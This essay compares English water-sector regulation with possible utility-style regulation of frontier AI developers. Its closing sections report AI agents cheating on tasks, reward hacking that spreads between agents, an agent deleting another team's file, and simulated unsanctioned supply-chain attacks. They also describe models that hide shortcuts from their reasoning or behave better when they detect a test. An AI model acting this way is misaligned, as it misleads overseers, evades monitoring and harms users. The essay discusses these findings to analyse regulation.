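The alternative is special administration, in which a court-appointed administrator keeps the water running while looking for new owners. Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, in *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), argues that Thames should already be in special administration. Ministers said in January that they would apply for it if the company became insolvent. Tying it to insolvency makes it a weak deterrent to polluting, because a company can perform badly for years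 while still paying its debts.

### Letting companies mark their own work

Most of what regulators know about sewage comes from the companies. Under operator self-monitoring, a company samples the treated water leaving its own works and sends the results to the Environment Agency. This is cheap, but it lets a company improve its reported results without improving its sewage works.

Southern Water, which serves much of the south-east coast, avoided recording some test failures at its sewage works between 2010 and 2017. When a works was likely to fail, staff sometimes stopped the flow, for example by sending sewage elsewhere in tankers, so the sampler found nothing to test. In 2019 Southern agreed to a £126 million package with Ofwat, nearly all of it in rebates to customers. In 2021 a court fined it £90 million for 6,971 illegal discharges. Ofwat had already fined the company about a decade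 earlier for misreporting its customer service.

Even large penalties deter much less after such a delay. At a discount rate of 7%, a £90 million fine paid 11 years after an offence is equivalent to a fine of about £43 million at the time. Some of the owners and managers who gained from the offence may also have left by then.

Regulators also knew very little about storm overflows, which release diluted but untreated sewage when heavy rain fills the sewers. Many English sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipe, and without overflows they could flood streets and homes. The law allows spills in exceptional conditions. Only about 7% of overflows had monitors in 2010, but all of them did by the end of 2023.

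| Year | Spills | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 403,000 | 3.1 million |
| 2021 | 373,000 | 2.7 million |
| 2022 | 301,000 | 1.8 million |
| 2023 | 464,000 | 3.6 million |
| 2024 | 450,000 | 3.6 million |

These figures can't show whether spills are more common than in 1989, because nobody counted them then. They also don't show how much sewage escaped, because the monitors record only when a spill starts and stops, so a long, small spill adds more hours than a short, large one. But they do show that many overflows were operating far more often than "exceptional" would suggest. In 2021 Ofwat and the Environment Agency opened large investigations into whether sewage works were treating as much as their permits required.

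The Agency now scores each company on both the number of pollution incidents and the share of them that the company reports itself (*Anglian Water EPA data report 2025*, 2026). If the Agency scored only the number, a company could improve its score by not looking for incidents. The self-reporting share still leaves out incidents that nobody discovers, so the parliamentary committee wants outsiders to verify companies' data.

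### Payments, fines and bonuses

Since the price control that began in 2015, Ofwat has rewarded and penalised water companies for their performance on measures such as leakage, sewer flooding and pollution, much as Ofgem does for power cuts. For 2023/24, the companies together had to return £157.6 million to customers. In 2025 Ofwat also fined Thames £104.5 million for failures in managing its sewage works and £18.2 million for paying dividends it should not have paid.

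Such penalties are meant to be paid by shareholders, who then press managers to do better. Once losses have used up the shareholders' stake, a further penalty falls on lenders or reduces the money available for repairs. The rescue plan for Thames reserves £1.47 billion for possible fines (EconoTimes, *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization*, 2026). The committee opposes larger fines because it heard that they can start a "doom loop", in which a company becomes less able to afford the work that prevents pollution. It prefers quicker intervention in failing companies, backed by a real threat of special administration.

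That argument is strongest for heavily indebted companies. A company with plenty of shareholders' money can pay a fine and still repair its sewers, so limits on borrowing would also make fines more useful.

Another approach is to penalise executives instead of companies. A 2025 law blocks bonuses at any company that receives the lowest environmental rating or causes a Category 1 pollution incident, the most serious kind. There were six such incidents in 2025, and the rules blocked bonuses for six chief executives, according to *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution* (2026), published by Defra, the environment ministry. Defra says executives are still being rewarded despite persistent failure, and plans to tighten the ban.

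The nine companies' ratings for 2025 totalled 16 stars out of 36, the lowest since the ratings began in 2011, according to a Liberal Democrat press release, *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. Southern, South West, Thames and Yorkshire received one star out of four, four others received two, and only Severn Trent received four. The Agency has tightened its criteria over the years, so a fall in stars can overstate a fall in performance. The committee's full report, *Reforming the water sector* (2026), notes that companies' compliance with a range of the criteria improved between 2011 and 2024.

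A company can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In the six months to September 2026, Southern Water reduced its leaks but had more serious pollution incidents, according to its own summary in OnTheWight's *Southern Water interim report* (2026).

### Why the sewers failed

The companies tend to blame price caps for holding bills too low. Average bills fell in real terms during the 2010s, and the Commission found a plausible way the caps could have left maintenance underfunded. Ofwat based maintenance allowances largely on past spending. If a company's sewers need £120 million of work a year but it has been spending £100 million, this method allows £100 million again. After three five-year price controls, the company has £300 million of overdue work, and its accounts do not show the backlog.

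Companies also had a reason not to ask for more, because Ofwat rewarded business plans close to its own view of costs. The reward was meant to discourage exaggeration, but the Commission thinks it may have led companies to hide the gap between what they requested and what they needed. Ofwat's models compare companies' costs with one another, so they would not reveal the gap if every company had spent too little.

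Critics of privatisation blame payments to shareholders. Dividends are partly the price of raising money, and a public owner would also have had to pay interest on its borrowing. Payments did more damage when they came from doing less work. Since 2015 Ofwat has set a single allowance for total expenditure (totex), as Ofgem does. If a company postpones £20 million of sewer repairs and keeps half of any underspending, its shareholders gain £10 million. The Commission warned that companies could count such cuts as efficiency savings and pay them out as dividends. Totex also made maintenance easier to cut because companies could move money freely between maintenance and construction.

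Welsh Water is a useful check on this explanation because it has had no shareholders since 2001 but has the same economic regulator and price caps as the English companies. In 2025 it had eight Category 2 pollution incidents, the second most serious kind, and one of the worst records in England and Wales (Shipton, *Welsh Water criticised for high incidence of serious pollution incidents*, 2026). Severn Trent, which pays dividends to stock-market investors, had the best rating in England. Removing shareholders is not enough to prevent pollution, though it does prevent owners from taking out money as Thames's did.

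State-owned Scottish Water is better evidence for public ownership. It pays no dividends and borrows from the Scottish government. By one estimate, it invested about a third more per household than the English companies in the two decades after its creation in 2002. About two-thirds of Scotland's waters are in good condition, compared with a seventh of England's. But Scotland has far fewer people per square kilometre and less intensive farming, so its rivers would probably be cleaner whoever owned the water company. Scottish Water was also much slower to monitor its overflows, so spills in the two countries cannot be compared fairly.

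Scotland differs from England in how it regulates water as well as in who owns it. The Scottish regulator has let Scottish Water negotiate priorities and bills with a body representing customers, while still using English and Welsh companies' costs to judge the utility's efficiency. Good results in Scotland could therefore come from public ownership, negotiation, or higher investment.

Old sewers and heavier rain caused some of the spills. The number of spills rose by 54% between 2022 and 2023, far too quickly for the sewers' condition to be the main cause of the increase, and 2023 was much wetter. But rain can't explain why Southern Water falsified its samples, or why a treatment works would release sewage before treating as much as its permit required.

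Weak enforcement explains those failures better. Government funding for the Environment Agency's environmental protection work fell by more than half during the 2010s, while the Agency relied on data from companies that had a reason to hide bad news. It also often used agreements under which offenders promise to stop and repair the damage, and the committee found that these sometimes failed to deter. Low allowances may have left companies with too little money for good sewers, but they did not force companies to conceal the results. Low allowances and weak enforcement also reinforced each other, because a regulator that doesn't know how many spills occur can't work out how much it would cost to prevent them.

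Ofwat's 2024 price review has since allowed much more spending, about £104 billion over five years, and raised average bills by 36% before inflation. Higher bills would solve only the first problem.

### A regulator that knows each company

The Independent Water Commission, chaired by Jon Cunliffe, made 88 recommendations in July 2025. For England, it proposed a single regulator to replace Ofwat and the Drinking Water Inspectorate and take over the water functions of the Environment Agency and Natural England, the government's adviser on nature. It also recommended separate maintenance allowances that companies could not spend on other things, and a power to block unsuitable new owners.

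The Commission's largest change would be to supervise water companies somewhat as financial regulators supervise banks. A team of engineers, accountants and other specialists would follow each company continuously and use what it learned to help set prices. The Commission wanted the team's judgement to have broadly equal weight with statistical comparisons between companies. If the comparison puts a company's maintenance needs at £100 million, but engineers who have inspected its sewers put them at £140 million, the allowance might be about £120 million.

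Supervision could catch problems that formulas miss, such as a safe-looking company with rapidly growing debts or a sewage works that never seems to have any flow to sample. It also gives the company more to gain from persuading its supervisors. In the example, convincing them that it needs £180 million would add another £20 million to the allowance. Friendships or job offers could also influence supervisors, a risk that statistical models avoid even though they can be wrong.

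In its report of 4 November 2026, the parliamentary committee tentatively supported the merged regulator but said it was "particularly concerned about the risk of regulatory capture". A captured regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without corruption, because staff who work with one company for years may come to accept its account of what is possible, or hope to work there later. Merging the regulators also removes a safeguard, because a separate environmental regulator can object when an economic regulator is too lenient.

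The Commission had anticipated some of this and recommended a published method of supervision, internal checks that teams treat companies consistently, strict rules on staff moving to and from the industry, and salaries outside normal public-sector limits. The committee also wants Defra to audit the recruitment rules and independent regional water authorities to provide their own analysis. It asked for the regulator to explain its decisions publicly and for Parliament to oversee its top appointments. These measures would make capture harder, but the regulator would still depend on companies for information. Unannounced inspections and automatic monitors would reduce that dependence more directly.

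### Waiting for the Water Bill

The government accepted five of the Commission's recommendations on the day they were published, including one to abolish Ofwat, according to CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* (2025). It accepted many more in its January 2026 white paper, *A new vision for water*. Most of the structural changes need an act of Parliament.

Ministers now also plan to use the Water Bill to repeal privatisation-era limits, all below 3%, on the government's stake in each major English water company (Business Quarter, *Water Bill widens state ownership options*, 2026). They still expect private investors to provide most of the money.

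In November the government also asked local leaders to set up eight regional water councils, one for each river basin district. The minister's statement, *Regional water councils* (Hardy, 2026), says the councils will identify priorities and help shape existing plans. The Commission had wanted regional authorities with control over some of the companies' investment. Unless the councils gain similar powers and their own analysts, they are unlikely to provide the independent check on the new regulator that the committee asked for.

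Ministers promised the bill in 2026 but had not published it by 2 December. Ofwat therefore has to judge the rescue of Thames Water under existing law, more than 16 months after the government announced that it would abolish Ofwat.

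## Whether a frontier AI developer could be regulated like a utility

Ofwat can set water prices for five years at a time because tap water hardly changes and each household has only one supplier. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, compete with one another and replace their products every few months. A near-monopoly is still hypothetical, and even if one emerged, a regulator would have trouble deciding what to price.

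### Several rivals at the frontier

One way to compare models is to ask people which of two answers they prefer and turn their votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anthropic was 22 points ahead of OpenAI, which means people would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. It was 79 points ahead of China's DeepSeek, which implies 61%.

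Companies were still competing for the lead in November, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top two scores on a broader index of capabilities, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Chinese companies are some months behind with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October the best of these performed about as well in cyber-security as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier.

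Yet a developer's costs look somewhat like those of a natural monopoly, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If two companies had each spent that much on training to serve the same customers, the total would have been $10.9 billion instead of $6.8 billion. But competition probably causes some of the training spending, so a monopoly might need to spend less.

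Rising costs could eventually leave one developer far ahead. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If that bill keeps quadrupling every year, few companies will be able to pay it, though several can so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counted five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reported that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

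A monopoly could also arise in other ways. The cloud companies that own most of the chips might favour one developer. A developer with far more users would see more of its models' mistakes and could use them to train better models. A government might license only one or two companies to train the most dangerous models. And if AI takes over most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly.

Even if one developer had a monopoly, it might cover only the newest models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Customers content with last year's abilities could avoid the monopolist's prices. A regulator would mainly need to protect customers who needed the latest model, for which it would have the least historical cost data.

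### A product that keeps changing

Developers update their models almost weekly, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Major replacements are also frequent. Between September 2024 and April 2025, four successive models from OpenAI and Google set new records on Epoch AI's index.

A regulator could cap the price of a token, the fragment of text by which developers often charge, but a developer could then earn more by making its models' answers longer. Capping the price of a given level of performance would avoid this problem, but the cost of any given level falls very quickly.

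Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmark tests in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Suppose a developer charges $100 for work that costs it $100, including a normal return. At that rate of decline, the same work would cost $7.69 a year later, so with no inflation the correct X would be 92.3%. The table shows what happens if the regulator sets a different X.

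| X | Price after a year | Profit or loss | As a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as in BT's first cap | $97 | +$89.31 | +1,161% |
| 80% | $20 | +$12.31 | +160% |
| 92.3% | $7.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | $5 | −$2.69 | −35% |

An X of 80% would be unheard of for a utility, yet here it is far too low and lets the developer charge more than two and a half times its costs. If costs fall k-fold,

profit as a share of cost = k × (1 − X) − 1

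If an AI developer's costs fall by a factor of 13 in a year (k = 13), an error of one percentage point in X, the annual price cut the cap requires, changes profit by 13% of the reduced cost. For an electricity network whose costs fall by 3% a year, the same error changes profit by about 1% of cost.

The regulator could easily be wrong by much more than one point. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The rate was 75-fold a year when a model first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites research that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. The correct X would be 96% for the first test and 69% for the second.

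These estimates also come from a competitive market. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors force the price down. A monopolist would face less pressure to cut prices, so past price cuts may be a poor guide to how fast its costs will fall.

The regulator could reset the cap every three months, but this would remove most of the cap's incentive to cut costs. At a discount rate of 7%, a developer would keep only about 2% of the value of a permanent saving. It would keep about a quarter of a saving that lasted only a year before a new model replaced the old one. Even with frequent resets, a developer could obey a strict cap on its old model while charging whatever it liked for the next one, unless the regulator also set a starting price for each new model.

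### Chips, staff and rented computers

Rate-of-return regulation avoids having to predict X, but it requires an asset base. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025 give a rough idea of the asset base a regulator would find.

| Type of cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | $4.1 billion | 42% |
| Computing power for serving customers | $2.7 billion | 28% |
| Everything else, including staff | $2.9 billion | 30% |

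The last row is what remains of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, excluding depreciation, interest and tax. Epoch AI worked out these figures from reports in The Information, a news site. It had better evidence for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

Data centres and chips would count as capital, and pay for researchers and the staff who test models for dangerous behaviour would count as operating expenditure. But cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer that rents its chips has a small asset base, and the rent counts as operating expenditure.

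An allowed return above the developer's cost of capital would encourage it to buy chips rather than rent them. If it bought $20 billion worth and the return were one percentage point above that cost, it would gain $200 million in the first year. It would gain nothing by renting the same chips, even if renting were cheaper.

The regulator would also have to decide whether a trained model is an asset. If it added $4.1 billion of training costs to the asset base and spread them over two years, customers would pay $2.05 billion a year plus a return, even if a better model replaced this one after six months. If it treated training as an operating expense, customers would pay the whole sum at once. Either way, it would need a policy on failed training runs, which can be a normal part of research or a sign of bad management.

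A frontier developer's spending would be harder to forecast than any utility network's. Spending on computing is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If a regulator allowed for threefold growth and the developer needed fourfold, the allowance would be 25% too small after one year and 44% too small after two.

For developers that belong to larger companies, even past costs would be hard to establish. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million top-end chips of a standard type. The range is wide largely because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. A regulator could demand the accounts, but Google would still have some freedom in allocating shared costs.

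### Safety spending without a definition

Public information about safety spending is even poorer. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), says the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. It gives no figure, and it counts informing the public and advocating regulation as well as research.

Ball's list of safeguards is more specific and includes checking training data for security flaws, research on controlling models, defences against users who try to bypass a model's restrictions, and monitoring for illegal use. But much of this work also improves the product. Business customers want a model that follows instructions and that outsiders cannot hijack, so a developer would do some of this work even if it had no concern for the public.

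A developer's reported safety spending could vary several-fold depending on how safety is defined. Suppose a company with Anthropic's 2025 costs spent $300 million on separate safety teams and $900 million on training its models to behave reliably. It could honestly report that safety took either 3% or 12% of its spending. If a regulator funded safety separately, the company would have a reason to use the broader definition, just as gas companies have a reason to relabel ordinary maintenance as safety work.

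### The case for utility rules

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees a future "where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman (2026) quotes the remark in *AI as a Public Utility* and explains what it could mean in law. American governments have applied utility rules to railways, banks, insurers and blacksmiths. These businesses typically provided a service that many others depended on, in markets where competition worked badly. The law does not require a monopoly, because competition can also work badly in an oligopoly or when customers find it hard to switch.

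The legal barrier to regulating AI developers is therefore lower than the economic one. Utility law also includes many tools besides price control. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that several layers of the industry, from chips to applications, are already highly concentrated. The tools in an earlier draft (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2023) include separating businesses that a company might use to favour itself, requiring equal access for all customers, licensing, publicly owned alternatives and rate regulation. Regulators could require a developer to serve competing businesses on equal terms without forecasting costs.

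Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They recommended both antitrust enforcement and standards for quality, including safety.

Price regulation might suit cloud companies better than AI developers, because an hour's use of a particular chip is a clearer unit to price than an AI model's answer, and cloud companies have a substantial asset base. The largest were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* compares cloud companies to the American railways, which secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50% until regulators made their rates public. But a fair price for the use of chips would not make a developer test its models carefully.

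### Regulating risk instead of price

The leading proposals of 2026 mostly would not regulate prices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposed testing modelled on aviation, with a government power to block releases.

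A regulator can judge an AI developer's practices without defining a unit of AI or estimating a cost of capital, but it still needs expertise. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that governments lack this expertise at first. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight and adding detailed rules later, because a regulator can judge a company's practices more easily than it can prescribe them. By that reasoning, a price formula would be a bad place to start because it is a very detailed rule.

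Ball prefers private regulators. Government-approved bodies would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among these bodies could produce better methods but could also reward the most lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against that. He would regulate the whole company instead of each model, so constant model updates would matter less.

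In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends keeping liability and requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that competition leads developers to do too little safety research, since each pays the full cost of its own research while rivals share the benefit. Developers may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, as PG&E was. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, that would inspect them and charge more for greater risk. The insurer would have little experience of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so its inspections might reduce risk more than its pricing would.

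### Who would benefit from the rules

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics want regulation but distrust those proposing it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that holds back its competitors. That gives Congress a reason to examine the details, but it is not evidence that the risks are invented.

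Cooperation between developers raises a similar suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. If companies were allowed to agree on how fast to develop models, they might find it easier to agree on prices too. Customers would then face something like a monopoly even with four or five suppliers.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They blame today's concentration partly on Congress's failure to regulate neighbouring markets, such as cloud computing and search, when those markets were growing. But an agency overseeing a handful of developers would depend on them for information and experienced staff. Parliament's committee saw the same danger in the proposed water regulator.

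Safety rules could also unintentionally reduce competition. Ball notes that a threshold based on today's most advanced models will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. If testing and audits cost $500 million a year, a developer with revenue of $40 billion would spend about 1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $1 billion would spend half. The smaller company might then leave the market, and strict safety rules would have helped create a monopoly with unregulated prices.

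## What each design would do to an AI developer's safety spending

No regulator has set the prices of a frontier AI developer, so any prediction of how a developer would respond to price regulation is an inference from utilities and economic theory. Such inferences are fairly reliable about who would pay for a safety test, but much less reliable about whether the test would make a disaster less likely.

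### Two ways to do the same safety work

Suppose a monopoly developer can test its models for dangerous behaviour in two ways. It can spend 100 units of money (say, $100 million) on chips that last four years and run automated tests on them, or it can pay staff wages with the same present value to do equally good testing. The developer's cost of capital is 10%, and the testing prevents 150 units of harm to the public. The table shows what the developer gains or loses compared with doing no testing, leaving aside any extra sales to customers who want a safer model.

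| Payment rule | Testing with its own chips | Testing with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of return, 11% allowed | +2 | 0 |
| Price cap fixed for four years | −100 | −100 |
| Price cap plus a quality payment that captures the whole benefit | +50 | +50 |
| Price cap plus a quality payment that captures 40% of the benefit | −40 | −40 |
| Ring-fenced fund that repays the cost | 0 | 0 |

Under rate-of-return regulation, the developer earns one percentage point more than its cost of capital on the chips. This extra return is worth 1 in the first year and less each year as the chips lose value, with a total present value of about 2. The developer recovers the wages it pays staff but earns no profit on them. The resulting bias towards chips looks small, but nothing offsets it, because customers cover the cost either way. The developer would still prefer the chips if staff could do the same testing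 for 60.

A price cap removes the bias but gives the developer a reason to do no testing. A quality payment can reverse that incentive if the regulator can measure at least two-thirds of the benefit. The developer can spend the ring-fenced fund only on safety, so it no longer has a reason to skip the work, but the fund doesn't reward it for doing the work well.

### Paying for capability by accident

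Rate-of-return regulation would also reward the developer for making its models more capable. The extra percentage point applies to every chip in the asset base, whatever its use. If the regulator approved $10 billion of chips for training new models, the developer would gain about $200 million, a hundred times its gain from the safety-testing chips.

If the regulator paid the higher return only on safety equipment, it would need reliable records of how the developer used its chips, because chips, unlike gas mains, have more than one use, and a developer can move one from testing to training in an afternoon. It would also need a definition of safety work that the developer could not stretch to cover other work. Setting the allowed return equal to the cost of capital would be simpler and would remove the reward for both safety and training investment, but the regulator would have to estimate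 the cost of capital for a very unusual company.

A price cap could have the same side effect if it covered only existing models. The developer would then earn the most by investing in its next model, whose price was not yet capped, and spending as little as possible on testing the current one.

### What a safer model is worth to its seller

The most important private reason for safety spending is missing from the table: customers may pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this reason mathematically for a provider that sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, not the provider's. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each business over the fee.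 Each business may add more safety training before it competes for customers.

If the provider trains on n examples and a business adds k of its own, the cost of accidents to that business for each unit it sells is

accident cost = b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here b is how costly accidents are, β is how quickly training reduces them, and ρ, which is less than 1, reflects that the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. Each business adds examples until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches

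target = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

A measures how strongly the business's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of one more example. If β is 1 and heavier fines make accidents four times as costly, the target doubles.

Under the formula, requiring a minimum level of safety training from the provider makes chatbots safer only if the minimum exceeds the total that businesses would choose anyway. Suppose that total is 100 and the provider contributes 40, so each business adds 60. If a regulator requires the provider to contribute 70, each business cuts its own contribution to 30, and the chatbots are exactly as safe as before. A requirement below 100 may still save money, because the provider's training replaces work that every business was doing separately. A minimum for the finished chatbot raises total safety training whenever it exceeds what businesses would choose anyway, and it never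 leads the provider to do less.

Without regulation, the provider may invest too little in safety because it has to share the benefit with its customers. Suppose an improvement costs the provider $60 million and saves its customers $100 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of the saving, it gets back only $50 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. It invests even less when it charges by the token, because those fees discourage customers from using the model. The businesses that use the model, by contrast, generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a business with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals.

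Tsoy also finds that very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market or deter businesses from using AI. Fines increase safety but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. Moving some of the existing liability for accidents from the businesses to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

Tsoy's model contains no price control, but its logic suggests what a cap on the provider's fees would do. In the model, the provider invests in safety because it can then charge more. Under a cap it could not charge more, so it would gain from safety only if people used its AI model more. Its position would be like that of the water company that would not improve its pressure at a fixed price. The provider also could not pass on liability through higher fees, so who pays for accidents would start to matter. Tsoy does not derive these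 effects.

The results are also purely theoretical. They assume that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, that the businesses are alike, and that AI does not let one of them drive the others out. Most importantly, the model covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice but excludes catastrophic risks.

### What a quality incentive could count

If a cap weakens the developer's reason to invest in safety, a quality payment has to replace it, and the regulator needs a measure on which to base that payment. One candidate is how often AI agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using (Faisal 2026,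 *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A measure that separates products this clearly would appeal to a regulator. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, so developers cannot simply train their models on the answers.

The measure is much less precise for models with similar scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the margin of error extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a regulator paid $10 million for each percentage point, that range would be worth $66 million. More runs would narrow it but would not settle which kinds of misbehaviour to include. That choice matters because Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private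 evaluations to developers, so a regulator would want to commission its own tests.

A second test was less favorable to OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated cyber-security exercises and watched for attacks on software outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this earlier version of Astra made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they involve different versions and tasks. But the multitask theory predicts that a developer paid only for its results on the first test would have no reason to improve on the second.

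Test scores may also be a poor guide to how agents behave in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer could therefore earn a reward for agents that behave well alone, then sell them to customers who run hundreds together.

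Detection is imperfect too. AISI uses another AI model to look for cheating in records of agents' actions, and treats its counts as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, says its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. If a regulator paid for low counts, a developer whose agents cheated in ways the monitor missed would receive the same reward as one whose agents did not cheat. According to The Decoder, AISI also warns that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays the same, because more capable models may find cheats that do more damage.

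Regulators could instead count complaints, as they do for telephones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. About 41% involved no real damage and 3.4% involved severe or irreversible harm. These reports come from real use, which is an advantage over laboratory tests, but nobody has verified them, and they come largely from sites that programmers use. Popular products will also attract more reports, so a payment based on them would need usage figures for each model. It would also reward developers for making complaints harder to file.

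### When the score improves and the behaviour does not

Any of these indicators could become less accurate once money depends on it. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. Before this training, the model takes 400 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 300 of them. Afterwards, it still takes 400 but mentions only 100.

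A regulator that counted the shortcuts a model openly discusses in its reasoning would record a two-thirds fall and pay the developer for it, but would lose much of its ability to detect shortcuts. This could happen without anyone at the developer intending it, because training favours whatever avoids the penalty. Many safety researchers therefore advise developers not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A quality payment tied to that reasoning would give a developer a financial reason to ignore this advice.

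Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it shows the effect of only one sentence in one environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

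peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. The automated grader had flagged several runs that looked honest at first, and only a closer reading revealed that the model had misdescribed its own code. This is the sort of work that a rate-of-return developer would have no financial reason to give to staff if it could buy more automated graders instead.

A regulator could reduce these problems by changing the tests often, keeping some of them secret even from the developer's managers, and drawing samples from real use. It could also keep the payment small, because a weak reward did less damage than a strong one in the example of the network's repair crews. But a small payment may not cover the cost of the safety work.

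### Why payment by results fails for disasters

Cheating at least happens often enough to count. A catastrophe, such as an AI system helping someone to release a dangerous virus, has no yearly rate that a regulator could compare with a target. A regulator could offer a bonus for each year without one, but the bonus would have to be enormous. Suppose $100 million of testing a year lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The developer would earn the bonus in 99.9% of years instead of 99.8%, so the testing pays only if the bonus exceeds

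$100 million / 0.001 = $100 billion a year

The developer would collect nearly all of that without doing any testing. A $100 billion penalty after a catastrophe would provide the same incentive at no cost to the public, if the developer could pay it. But the harm might far exceed the company's value, and a company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for.

Most of the victims would not be customers either. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from those that harm other people. Buyers who expect to be hurt will pay less or go elsewhere, which adds to the pressure from liability, but people who never bought the product can't respond this way. The prospect of a government rescue may further weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident about risks they have never experienced.

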